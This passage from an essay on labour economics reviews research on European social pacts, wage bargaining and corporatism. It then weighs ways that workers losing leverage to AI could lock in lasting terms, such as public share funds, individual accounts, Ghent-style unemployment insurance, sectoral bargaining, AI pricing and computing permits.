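Austria is the most surprising case, because its governments had discussed nearly every important social policy with the unions and chambers since the Second World War. In early 2000 the union confederation opposed pension cuts proposed by the Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party. The People's Party then formed a government with the populist Freedom Party, which had campaigned against union privileges, and passed a very similar reform. Strikes and demonstrations by about a million workers failed to stop another pension reform in 2003. The chambers kept wage bargaining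 going, but they could not make the government negotiate over pensions.

Hamann and Kelly (2007), in *Party politics and the re-emergence of social pacts in Western Europe*, put more weight on votes. From case studies of the Netherlands, Ireland and Austria, they argue that parties choose pacts partly to lose fewer votes over unpopular policies. Even a majority government might therefore want a pact if it feared the next election.

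More recent evidence fits the weak-government theory less well. *Reassuring the Markets* (Tassinari 2025) uses 73 interviews to compare Portugal, Italy and Ireland during the euro crisis. In Portugal, both a minority government and a majority coalition pursued agreements with unions and employers. In Italy, Mario Monti's weak government and Matteo Renzi's stronger one both bypassed the unions. Tassinari argues that these governments wanted to convince lenders that reforms would go through, so they negotiated where a pact looked like a reliable way to carry them out and visibly excluded the unions where it did not.

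Even before the crisis, a government's weakness explained why pacts began much better than why they lasted. Irish partnership began under a minority government, but it continued in 1993 under a coalition with 101 of the 166 seats in parliament. Australia's Labor government had a clear majority when the Accord took effect. Both governments had found pacts useful for more than winning votes in parliament.

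### Crisis, past results and the balance of power

Economic crises preceded many pacts but did not reliably produce them. Colombo and colleagues found that inflation made a pact more likely, but only before 1989, and that slow growth had no clear effect. Tight monetary policy did not explain the changes that Baccaro and Simoni studied either. Austria's central bank, for example, had put low inflation first since the early 1980s, nearly two decades before the government stopped negotiating over pensions. Hancké and Rhodes make the more modest claim that outside pressure leads to a pact only when combined with suitable wage-setting institutions.

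Avdagic, Rhodes and Visser's *Social Pacts in Europe* (2011) follows six countries from the 1980s: Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands and Slovenia. The Spanish chapter, summarised in Mesch's review *Sozialpakte in Europa* (2012), covers two periods with similar unemployment but different outcomes. In 1984, with 22% of the workforce unemployed, the Socialist government signed a broad pact with the UGT union federation and the employers' association. In 1993, when unemployment was 23%, all attempts at a pact failed.

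By then employers expected high unemployment and temporary contracts to force concessions from the unions even without a pact, and the government could no longer afford to compensate anyone. The government had won employers' consent to the 1984 pact by making temporary contracts easier to use, which gave them part of this advantage and made the next pact harder to reach.

This strongly supports the importance of fallbacks. But Baccaro and Simoni found that employers' preferences did not explain the policy changes in their four cases. British industrialists campaigned against Thatcher's monetary policy, and Irish employers wanted to keep local bargaining in 1987. In Italy, employers left the 1995 pension talks, and the unions and government reached an agreement without them.

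However, those findings concern a government's decision to open talks. An Italian government could reform pensions without the employers' signature, but it could not have committed their profits without it. Employers also helped end national wage bargaining in Sweden and Ireland by withdrawing from it.

*Social Pacts in Europe* also asks why some pacts become routine. Specialists on each country considered five possible explanations:

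- Economic problems are pressing and the country has no other way to coordinate wages.
- Recent pacts have given all sides satisfactory results.
- The parties have built up trust and working relationships that they do not want to lose.
- They have come to see cooperation as fair and normal.
- The most powerful parties support the pact.

The specialists most often cited the support of powerful parties, often along with good results. Avdagic and colleagues found that pacts sometimes created a norm of cooperation, but never one strong enough to offset a shift in power or a severe economic setback. Spanish unions and employers made wage agreements for every year from 2002 to 2008, failed to reach one in the recession of 2009, and signed again in 2010.

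The book's bargaining model predicts agreement when one side is somewhat stronger than the other and both recognise it. When both sides saw themselves as weak, talks often failed, and if they did sign a pact, they usually could not enforce it. AI may make it harder to agree on who is stronger. Samsung's workers had exceptional leverage in 2026, but an employer planning to use robots might expect its position to improve within a few years.

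### What weakened unions signed

Unions that are losing members can still make a lasting agreement. In November 1982 Dutch unemployment was rising fast, and a new centre-right government was threatening to control wages by law. The leaders of the main union and employers' associations met in Wassenaar. The unions agreed to give up pay rises that would have matched inflation, and employers agreed to negotiate shorter working hours. The government did not sign, but it dropped its plan to intervene. Many industries cut the working week from 40 hours to 38 over the next few years.

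The Wassenaar Agreement was only a recommendation to negotiators in each industry, yet it began a long period of coordinated wage restraint. Dutch union density fell from about 35% in 1980 to about 25% in 1990. Molina and Rhodes contrast the Dutch unions with stronger German ones, which could refuse to negotiate the kind of labour market reforms the Dutch accepted. The Dutch unions' weakness seems to have made agreement easier, since the alternative was a wage policy imposed by the government.

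Rhodes (2001) calls the pacts of this later period "competitive corporatism" in *The Political Economy of Social Pacts*, a chapter in Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State*. The pacts aimed to keep a country competitive through wage moderation, lower social charges on employers and more flexible working conditions. The state was more involved than in the older Scandinavian bargains. It ratified agreements and could compensate or punish parties tempted to leave.

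Competitive corporatism did include some redistribution. Ireland brought organisations of the unemployed into its talks. A 1996 Dutch agreement gave temporary and part-time workers more protection while relaxing job security for permanent staff. But the gain for these less secure workers came partly from other workers, and it did not require a larger share for labour as a whole.

Molina and Rhodes find that unions in the 1990s exchanged restraint for a say in welfare reform and promises to promote employment, rather than for a larger social wage. *Competitive restructuring and industrial relations*, by Bieling and colleagues (2001), describes unions in these arrangements as "junior partners" who had little choice but to make competitiveness a common goal.

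Baccaro and Howell (2011), in *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory*, argue that centralised bargaining, once central to an egalitarian form of capitalism, had come to serve market liberalisation. They developed the argument in a book, *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation* (2017), using detailed studies of five countries and statistics for 15. Jefferys (2019), in *The neoliberal convergence of European industrial relations*, accepts the book's central finding that employers gained more discretion everywhere.

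The finding that employers gained discretion counts against treating a pact's survival as evidence of workers' power. Irish partnership, for example, lasted through a steep fall in the labour share. The finding does not prove that pacts made workers worse off, since Irish or Dutch unions might have done worse without them.

If unions' leverage fell much further, governments might stop offering even these terms. Baccaro and Simoni conclude that governments are most interested in negotiating when unions are neither too strong nor too weak. Unions too weak to block a policy have no concession to offer. Culpepper and Regan add in *Why don't governments need trade unions anymore?* that Irish and Italian unions had come to look like just another narrow interest group.

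Portugal is a partial exception. It had the lowest union density of the three countries Tassinari compared, yet unions and employers there signed agreements with the government on labour market reforms in 2011 and 2012, when lenders were demanding liberalisation. A weak union movement may therefore keep its place in the talks because its signature reassures a third party, even if it has little influence over the terms.

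Advanced AI would also reduce the value of wage restraint, the main thing unions offered in these pacts. If wages are 60% of a company's costs and unions accept pay 5% below what they could have won, the company saves 3% of its costs. If automation reduces wages to 10% of costs, the same restraint saves only 0.5%. The company would have little reason to give up profits in return, and the government would gain little competitiveness from the deal.

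A gradual loss of leverage could be hard to notice because the national talks might look much the same from outside while the terms got worse.

### Jobs and inequality

*Bargaining Structure, Corporatism and Macroeconomic Performance* (1988), by the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill, contains the best-known theory of how wage bargaining affects employment. They ranked 17 rich countries by how centralised their wage bargaining was. Countries at both ends tended to have better employment records than those in the middle, so a graph of unemployment against centralisation is hump-shaped.

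Suppose, for example, that bakery workers win a 10% pay rise and wages are half of a bakery's costs. If only one bakery raised its prices by 5% to pay for this, it would lose customers to the bakery next door, and workers who expect to lose their jobs will ask for less. If one union wins the rise from every bakery, customers can't find cheaper bread, so fewer jobs are at risk. The union's members also pay more for bread, but if bread is 2% of their spending, this costs them only 0.1% of their income.

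A national union that won a 10% pay rise for everyone would push up prices throughout the economy, which would cancel out much of the rise for its members. It therefore has a reason for restraint, much as Olson argued. Bargaining by industry gives the worst result in this model because the union is large enough to escape competition but too small for its members to bear much of the resulting price increase.

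In 1990 the economist David Soskice objected that Calmfors and Driffill had measured the level at which bargaining took place rather than the coordination between bargainers. Japan and Switzerland looked decentralised, but their employers coordinated pay closely. Once Soskice reclassified such countries, more coordination went with lower unemployment and their hump-shaped pattern disappeared. Foreign competition also weakens the argument about industry bargaining, because a car workers' union cannot stop customers from buying imported cars.

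Later data were less favourable to corporatism in general. Molina and Rhodes cite Woldendorp's 1997 study of eight small countries, in which the more corporatist ones did not usually perform better. They also cite Flanagan's 1999 finding that measures of corporatism from the 1980s explained little about economic performance in the 1990s.

The OECD returned to the question in its *Employment Outlook 2018* and in *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019). It compared 35 countries between 1980 and 2015, separating the level of bargaining from the degree of coordination. Countries with coordinated bargaining had higher employment and lower wage inequality than countries that bargained only within firms. Young people, women and low-skilled workers also did better at finding jobs. Centralised systems with high coverage tended to have slower productivity growth, but the OECD did not find this slowdown where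 industry agreements let firms adjust the terms.

This is encouraging evidence for coordinated wage-setting, which a country can have without a social pact, as Sweden now does. The results also concern inequality among wage earners, and reducing that would not be enough to share the gains from AI if a growing share of income went to owners, as it did in Ireland.

The effect of the pacts themselves is harder to measure, since countries do not sign them at random. Many governments turn to a pact in a recession, and the economy might have recovered without one. Countries whose organisations can make a deal may also have good training systems or stable governments, which could raise employment on their own. The OECD's comparisons adjust for some lasting differences between countries, but they still show only correlations.

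The studies of why pacts emerge have selection problems too. Baccaro and Simoni deliberately chose cases of extreme policy change, and all six countries in *Social Pacts in Europe* had experience of pacts. Colombo and colleagues included countries that never signed one. The usual statistical method for removing lasting national differences would have discarded those countries, so the study relied mainly on a method that keeps them. That method assumes that unmeasured national traits, such as a tradition of compromise, are unrelated to the conditions in the model. The assumption is doubtful, because such a tradition could easily produce both powerful union confederations and social pacts.

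## Terms that could outlast labour's leverage

Workers who have leverage now but may soon lose it are in a similar position to people without the vote in nineteenth-century Europe, who could sometimes threaten a revolution but could not rely on being able to do so again. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that ruling elites gave these people the vote rather than money because a promise of money was hard to believe. The elite could stop paying once the danger had passed, whereas the vote gave the poor some control over taxes in later years too.

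### Money now or power later

In their model, a rich elite sets taxes, and each year there is a probability q that the poor could carry out a revolution. The elite pays them in a dangerous year and stops in a quiet one. Suppose the payment is 10, and the poor give next year's income a weight of 0.9, as in the repeated game. In a dangerous year they can expect 10 now and an average of 10q in every later year, which is worth

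10 + 0.9 × 10q / (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90q.

The promise is worth 19 if the danger returns one year in ten and 82 if it returns four years in five, compared with 100 for an institution that secured the payment every year. If a revolution is worth 50 to the poor, money alone prevents one only when the chance of the danger returning in a given year is above about 44%. Below that, the elite has to share power to prevent one.

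Poor people who can often threaten a revolution may therefore get money without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the proposition behind this result, so the exact threshold is less certain than the reasoning about promises.

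Acemoglu and Robinson's best historical evidence is Britain's reform of 1832. Riots came before it, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The two economists accept that changing values and competition between parties also played a part. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize they shared that year, uses the commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions survive.

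The model holds q constant, but advanced AI could reduce it permanently. Suppose workers can obtain 10 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards. Those payments are worth 65 today, compared with 100 if they continued indefinitely. A union member who will retire within ten years loses no wages by accepting the temporary payments, but someone who starts work in year eleven gets nothing.

### How far the argument applies to AI

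In this model, the elite gives up power to avoid a revolution because it would lose everything in one. Owners lose much less in a strike, so they will concede less to prevent it. Samsung's owners agreed to pay about a tenth of chip profits for ten years under the threat of an exceptionally expensive strike. Most unions could not get that much, let alone a permanent share of ownership.

The elite must also find force unattractive. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) compare landowners with factory owners in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy. Land is easier to tax, so landowners have more to fear from voters. Factory owners lose more from turmoil because they rely on cooperation in the workplace. An automated data centre looks more like land, since it is hard to move out of a tax collector's reach once built and needs few workers. If the comparison holds, its owners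 would have more reason than today's employers to resist redistribution, and less to lose from a conflict.

The new institution also has to survive after the threat has gone. The 2000 model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. The later book suggests that they cannot because people form parties and unions once they have the vote, and would lose these if democracy fell. Australian superannuation has a similar defence, because millions of people have an account to lose.

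Owners also face a commitment problem, because voters who take 30% of a company today cannot easily promise to stop there. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that elites accept democracy more readily when its rules limit what the majority can take from them, as in South Africa's transition from apartheid. Unlike Meidner's plan, a pact could set a firm ceiling on the public's stake. This would reassure owners, but it would also bind later voters who might have good reasons to want more.

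All of this favours early negotiation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about bargaining between people and AI systems. A commitment device is most likely to work if people create it while they still have leverage, because its terms depend on their bargaining power at the time.

### What remains when one side walks away

A pact could leave people with yearly payments, individual accounts, collectively held shares or legal rights.

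| Term | If employers leave the pact | If parliament turns against it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly transfers | Payments under a contract stop when it ends, but taxes continue | It can cut the payment in the next budget | Alaska's dividend |
| Individual accounts | Voluntary contributions may stop, but balances remain | It can cut future contributions more easily than balances | Australian superannuation |
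| Collectively held shares | The shares remain, but the company can move profits elsewhere | It can abolish the fund | Sweden's wage-earner funds |
| Legal or constitutional rights | The rights still bind employers in the country | It can repeal an ordinary law, but a constitution is harder to change | Spain's duty to explain workplace algorithms |

Individual accounts look safest, but their value depends on how they are funded. If full automation sent nearly all income to the owners of capital, an account funded by a percentage of wages would be secure but nearly empty. Growiec and colleagues conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would most likely come from spreading ownership of capital, or from a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

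Shares would grow in value with the companies, and they carry votes. But a company can shift profits to another firm it controls, for instance by paying it high fees for software, so the fund would need shares in the parent company, where those profits end up.

A constitution protects only what it covers. Alaska's constitution prevents the state from spending the principal of the Permanent Fund but does not guarantee the dividend, and the legislature has cut only the dividend. A right can also remain in law but lose most of its value. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) describes a "captured democracy", in which elites respond to new formal rights by investing in informal power, and economic policy continues to favour the elites.

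*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more hopefully that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI even if AI systems control much of the economy. Both views could be right, because people can keep the vote while money increasingly determines what the elected government does. Even so, voters who own part of the wealth are probably harder to ignore than voters who depend on a yearly payment.

Combining the terms would deal with some of their weaknesses. A fund could own the shares and vote them together, while each resident held a unit in their own name that paid dividends but could not be sold. This would meet Meidner's objection that workers would sell their shares and weaken the fund. It would also give millions of people a reason to defend the fund, which the Swedish funds did not do. Parliament could still tax the dividends heavily.

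### A 30% stake in ten years or five

Suppose that unions expect their leverage to last ten years and want residents to own 30% of the country's large companies by then. By the dilution formula behind the Swedish plan, a company that issues a fraction g of its existing shares to the fund every year gives it 1 − 1/(1 + g)^n after n years. Setting this equal to 0.3 gives

g = (1 / 0.7)^(1/n) − 1.

g is about 3.6% for ten years and 7.4% for five. The table also shows what these issues cost the existing owners, assuming constant profits of 10% of equity and a discount factor of 0.9.

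| Schedule | New shares a year | Value of new shares, as a share of profits | Stake if issues stop after five years | Owners' loss, as a share of all future profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.4% | 74% | 30% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.6% | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| 20 years | 1.8% | 18% | 8.5% | 14% |

Even the ten-year schedule is nearly twice as fast as Meidner's, which took 20% of profits. If the unions lose their leverage after five years and the companies stop issuing shares, residents end up with 16% under the ten-year schedule, whereas a five-year schedule would already be finished. If there were a one-in-ten chance each year of losing leverage, a five-year schedule would have a 59% chance of finishing and a ten-year schedule 35%.

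But the faster schedule gives owners more reason to leave. Suppose moving abroad would cost them 22% of the value of their future profits. They would stay if the schedule ran for ten years, which would cost them 20%, but leave if it ran for five, which would cost them 25%. Their incentive to leave is strongest at the start, because the fund keeps the shares already issued and fewer remain to be issued each year. Owners who mean to resist will therefore resist early, as Swedish employers did.

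Public support may not last ten years either. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models how long people stay willing to revolt after a sharp fall in living standards. Their willingness fades as they get used to their new circumstances. If they are halfway adjusted after 1.4 to 3.1 years, the opportunity for revolt lasts roughly four to nine years. The estimate concerns revolutions and rests on research about happiness, so it is a weak guide to strikes or elections, but it is still a reason to doubt that anger over job losses could sustain support for a ten-year schedule.

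A company could instead issue all the shares in the first year and attach dividend rights to them in ten yearly steps. The owners would still lose 20%, but the fund could claim the later rights in court, without relying on a strike. Owners might refuse to sign because they could no longer hope to stop the transfer halfway.

Mobility is a harder problem when the owners are already abroad. If foreigners own 60% of the AI capital that serves a country, a 30% stake in the remaining 40% yields only 12% of the income from that capital. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to domestic inequality whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI systems.

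A government could demand shares in an AI developer's parent company in return for permission to sell in its market. The developer could not avoid this condition by moving its computers. The United States or the European Union might succeed, because a developer would lose a great deal by leaving their markets. A small country would probably lose access to the AI instead, unless it negotiated jointly with others.

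### Who speaks for people without jobs?

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player, but the people who need a share of AI wealth have no single representative. Union leaders answer to their members, most of whom have jobs. The unemployed, the young and people who are never hired would depend on the generosity of those negotiating the pact.

Unions that run unemployment insurance stay connected to members who lose their jobs. This arrangement is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began to subsidise union unemployment funds in 1901. Sweden, Denmark and Finland still have versions of it, and Belgian unions pay out most of the state's unemployment benefits. People join partly for the insurance, so fear of losing a job can increase membership.

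About half or more of employees belong to a union in all four countries, far above the average for rich countries. Norway gave up the system in 1938 and still has a union density of about 50%, so insurance cannot be the whole explanation. Changes within a country are better evidence of its effect. Sweden's government sharply raised insurance fees in 2007, and density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Finnish density fell from about 80% in the mid-1990s to about 60% two decades later, after an independent fund began to offer insurance without union membership.

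*Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) suggests why such a benefit might protect a group's power. If a government cannot commit to future policy and a group's influence depends on its size, the group may prefer a benefit that people get only by joining or staying. A universal payment might be more efficient, but it would give nobody a reason to belong. However, a benefit for staying in an occupation can also discourage people from leaving when the occupation is shrinking.

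Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes an American version. Unions and other certified worker organisations would run "worker choice" funds alongside the state systems. Workers who lost their jobs could choose one of these funds, which would pay benefits, help them find work and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would contribute to the funds, the federal government would subsidise them, and the state would transfer money for each worker who chose one. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

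The scheme would help unions meet people they now never reach, and the European evidence suggests it could slow their decline. Its finances depend on most people having jobs. At 5% unemployment there are 19 workers paying in for each person out of work, but at 25% there are three. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well. A union that depended on federal subsidies would also be vulnerable to a hostile government, as the Swedish funds were in 2007.

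More members would not necessarily mean more leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that a group needs a chokepoint to have leverage, even if the other side depends heavily on what it supplies. A large union of unemployed people would have no chokepoint, but it could still organise voters and give a government someone to negotiate with during a wave of protests.

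Unemployment insurance usually requires a work record, which young people may not have. Belgian unions, however, also pay a state allowance to some school-leavers who cannot find a job. Apprentices and many unemployed people belong to Austria's Chamber of Labour and can vote for its leaders, although fewer than half of all members have voted in recent elections. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) recommends funding community organisations as well as worker organisations to take part in decisions. This would include more people, but unless they could elect the organisations' leaders, funders would strongly influence who spoke for them.

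### Sectoral bargaining

Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry, including firms without a union. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* supports it, arguing that high union density is sometimes not enough. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, reports that American unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. It recommends that Congress pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and penalise employers who break labour law. Those gains show that unions can bargain over AI, but so few private-sector workers have a union that most would not benefit without wider coverage.

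The evidence for sectoral bargaining is better on pay than on technology. Industry agreements cover most workers in Spain and Austria despite modest union membership, and the OECD found less wage inequality where bargainers coordinate. These agreements cover new workers from their first day but give nothing to people whom no firm hires, and a higher pay floor may give firms another reason to automate. An agreement for bank workers would also bind the banks but not the company that sold them the AI.

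Sectoral bargaining is easy to repeal while it is new. New Zealand's Labour government passed a law for industry-wide "fair pay agreements" in 2022, and a conservative government repealed it in December 2023, before anyone had concluded an agreement. No worker had received a pay rise under the law, so hardly anyone had a concrete benefit to defend. A government that wanted such a law to last would do well to get the first agreements concluded before an election.

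### Parliament and the trustees

Bargains between large organisations also raise a democratic objection, because unions and employers' associations represent only their own members, while every adult has an equal vote for parliament. Spain's government put its 2021 labour reform to parliament as a decree that legislators could accept or reject but not amend, which kept the deal with unions and employers intact. Parliament still had the final decision, but people outside those organisations had little chance to change the details.

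The objection is more serious for terms meant to outlast the pact. They bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born if a later majority cannot repeal them, but may not protect those people if it can. Individual accounts are a reasonable compromise, because parliament can still change future contributions. A government could hold a referendum on a large public stake in companies. That would give unemployed people the same vote as union members, but children still could not vote, and the public might well reject the proposal.

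Whoever controls the shares will attract pressure too, because a fund with 30% of the largest AI companies would be worth influencing. Its trustees might come to side with the managers they are supposed to supervise. Residents could elect the trustees, but turnout may be low and companies could pay for campaigns. Dividing the shares among several funds, as Sweden did, would make it harder to capture them all, but each fund would have a weaker voice in each company.

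Residents would notice if their dividends stopped, but they would be less likely to notice trustees voting for a harmful merger.

### Cheaper AI as part of the bargain

An AI company could also contribute to a pact by charging less. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask how a company that cares about more than profit should price an AI that can do a particular job. A monopolist that wants only profit follows the rule

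(P − MC) / P = 1/ε,

where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M. A company that values wide access sets M below 1, while one that wants to avoid disrupting the labour market may set it above 1.

They apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that the AI costs half as much as a worker and that 4% of the workers in an affected occupation move to other work each year. If a job used to pay 100, the AI would cost 50, and a company that maximised profit would charge about 66 at first and 75 in the long run, which are markups of about 32% and 50%. A company that also valued the benefit to everyone else would charge about 57.5 at first and 60 later.

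The AI and the workers do identical work in this model, so the price of the AI is also the wage of anyone who stays in the job. The lower starting price cuts that wage from 66 to 57.5. A union for that occupation would want expensive AI, while most other people would want it cheap. A confederation that represented most of society would have to weigh these interests against each other, as LO did when it let weak firms close.

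Lehr and Restrepo favour low prices, except perhaps in the first few years. Protecting low-paid jobs helps poor households less than one might expect, because the average American cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect. A company that cared equally about welfare and stability would start with a markup of about 33% for the lowest-paid occupations and 15% for the best-paid, then move towards 20% for all occupations.

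This is a good argument for including prices in a pact while displaced workers can still find other jobs, as the model assumes. It is less useful once AI can do nearly everything, because people without an income cannot buy much even at low prices. Restrepo belongs to an advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI, although low markups would cost such a company money.

Countries that import AI have another reason to bargain over its price, since a lower markup keeps more of the gain at home. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) cites research by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton in which a foreign supplier's pricing affects both displaced workers' wages and how widely firms adopt AI. A temporarily high price could protect those workers, but the supplier would keep the extra revenue unless the pact also required it to give up part of its profits.

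A promise about prices has the same weakness as a yearly transfer, because the company can raise its price once the pact ends. Rights to computing power would last longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for an arrangement that would give people leverage similar to workers' power to withhold labour. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued permits for computing in their survey of policies. Such permits could provide that leverage if every resident owned an equal number and AI companies had to rent them.

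Residents would then have both an income and something to withhold. If a third of them refused to rent out their permits, up to a third of the country's permitted computing would have to stop. This would require a state willing to shut down data centres that ran without permits, and even then companies could serve customers from abroad. Residents would also need an organisation that could sustain the refusal, because rents would rise while it lasted and reward anyone who abandoned it.
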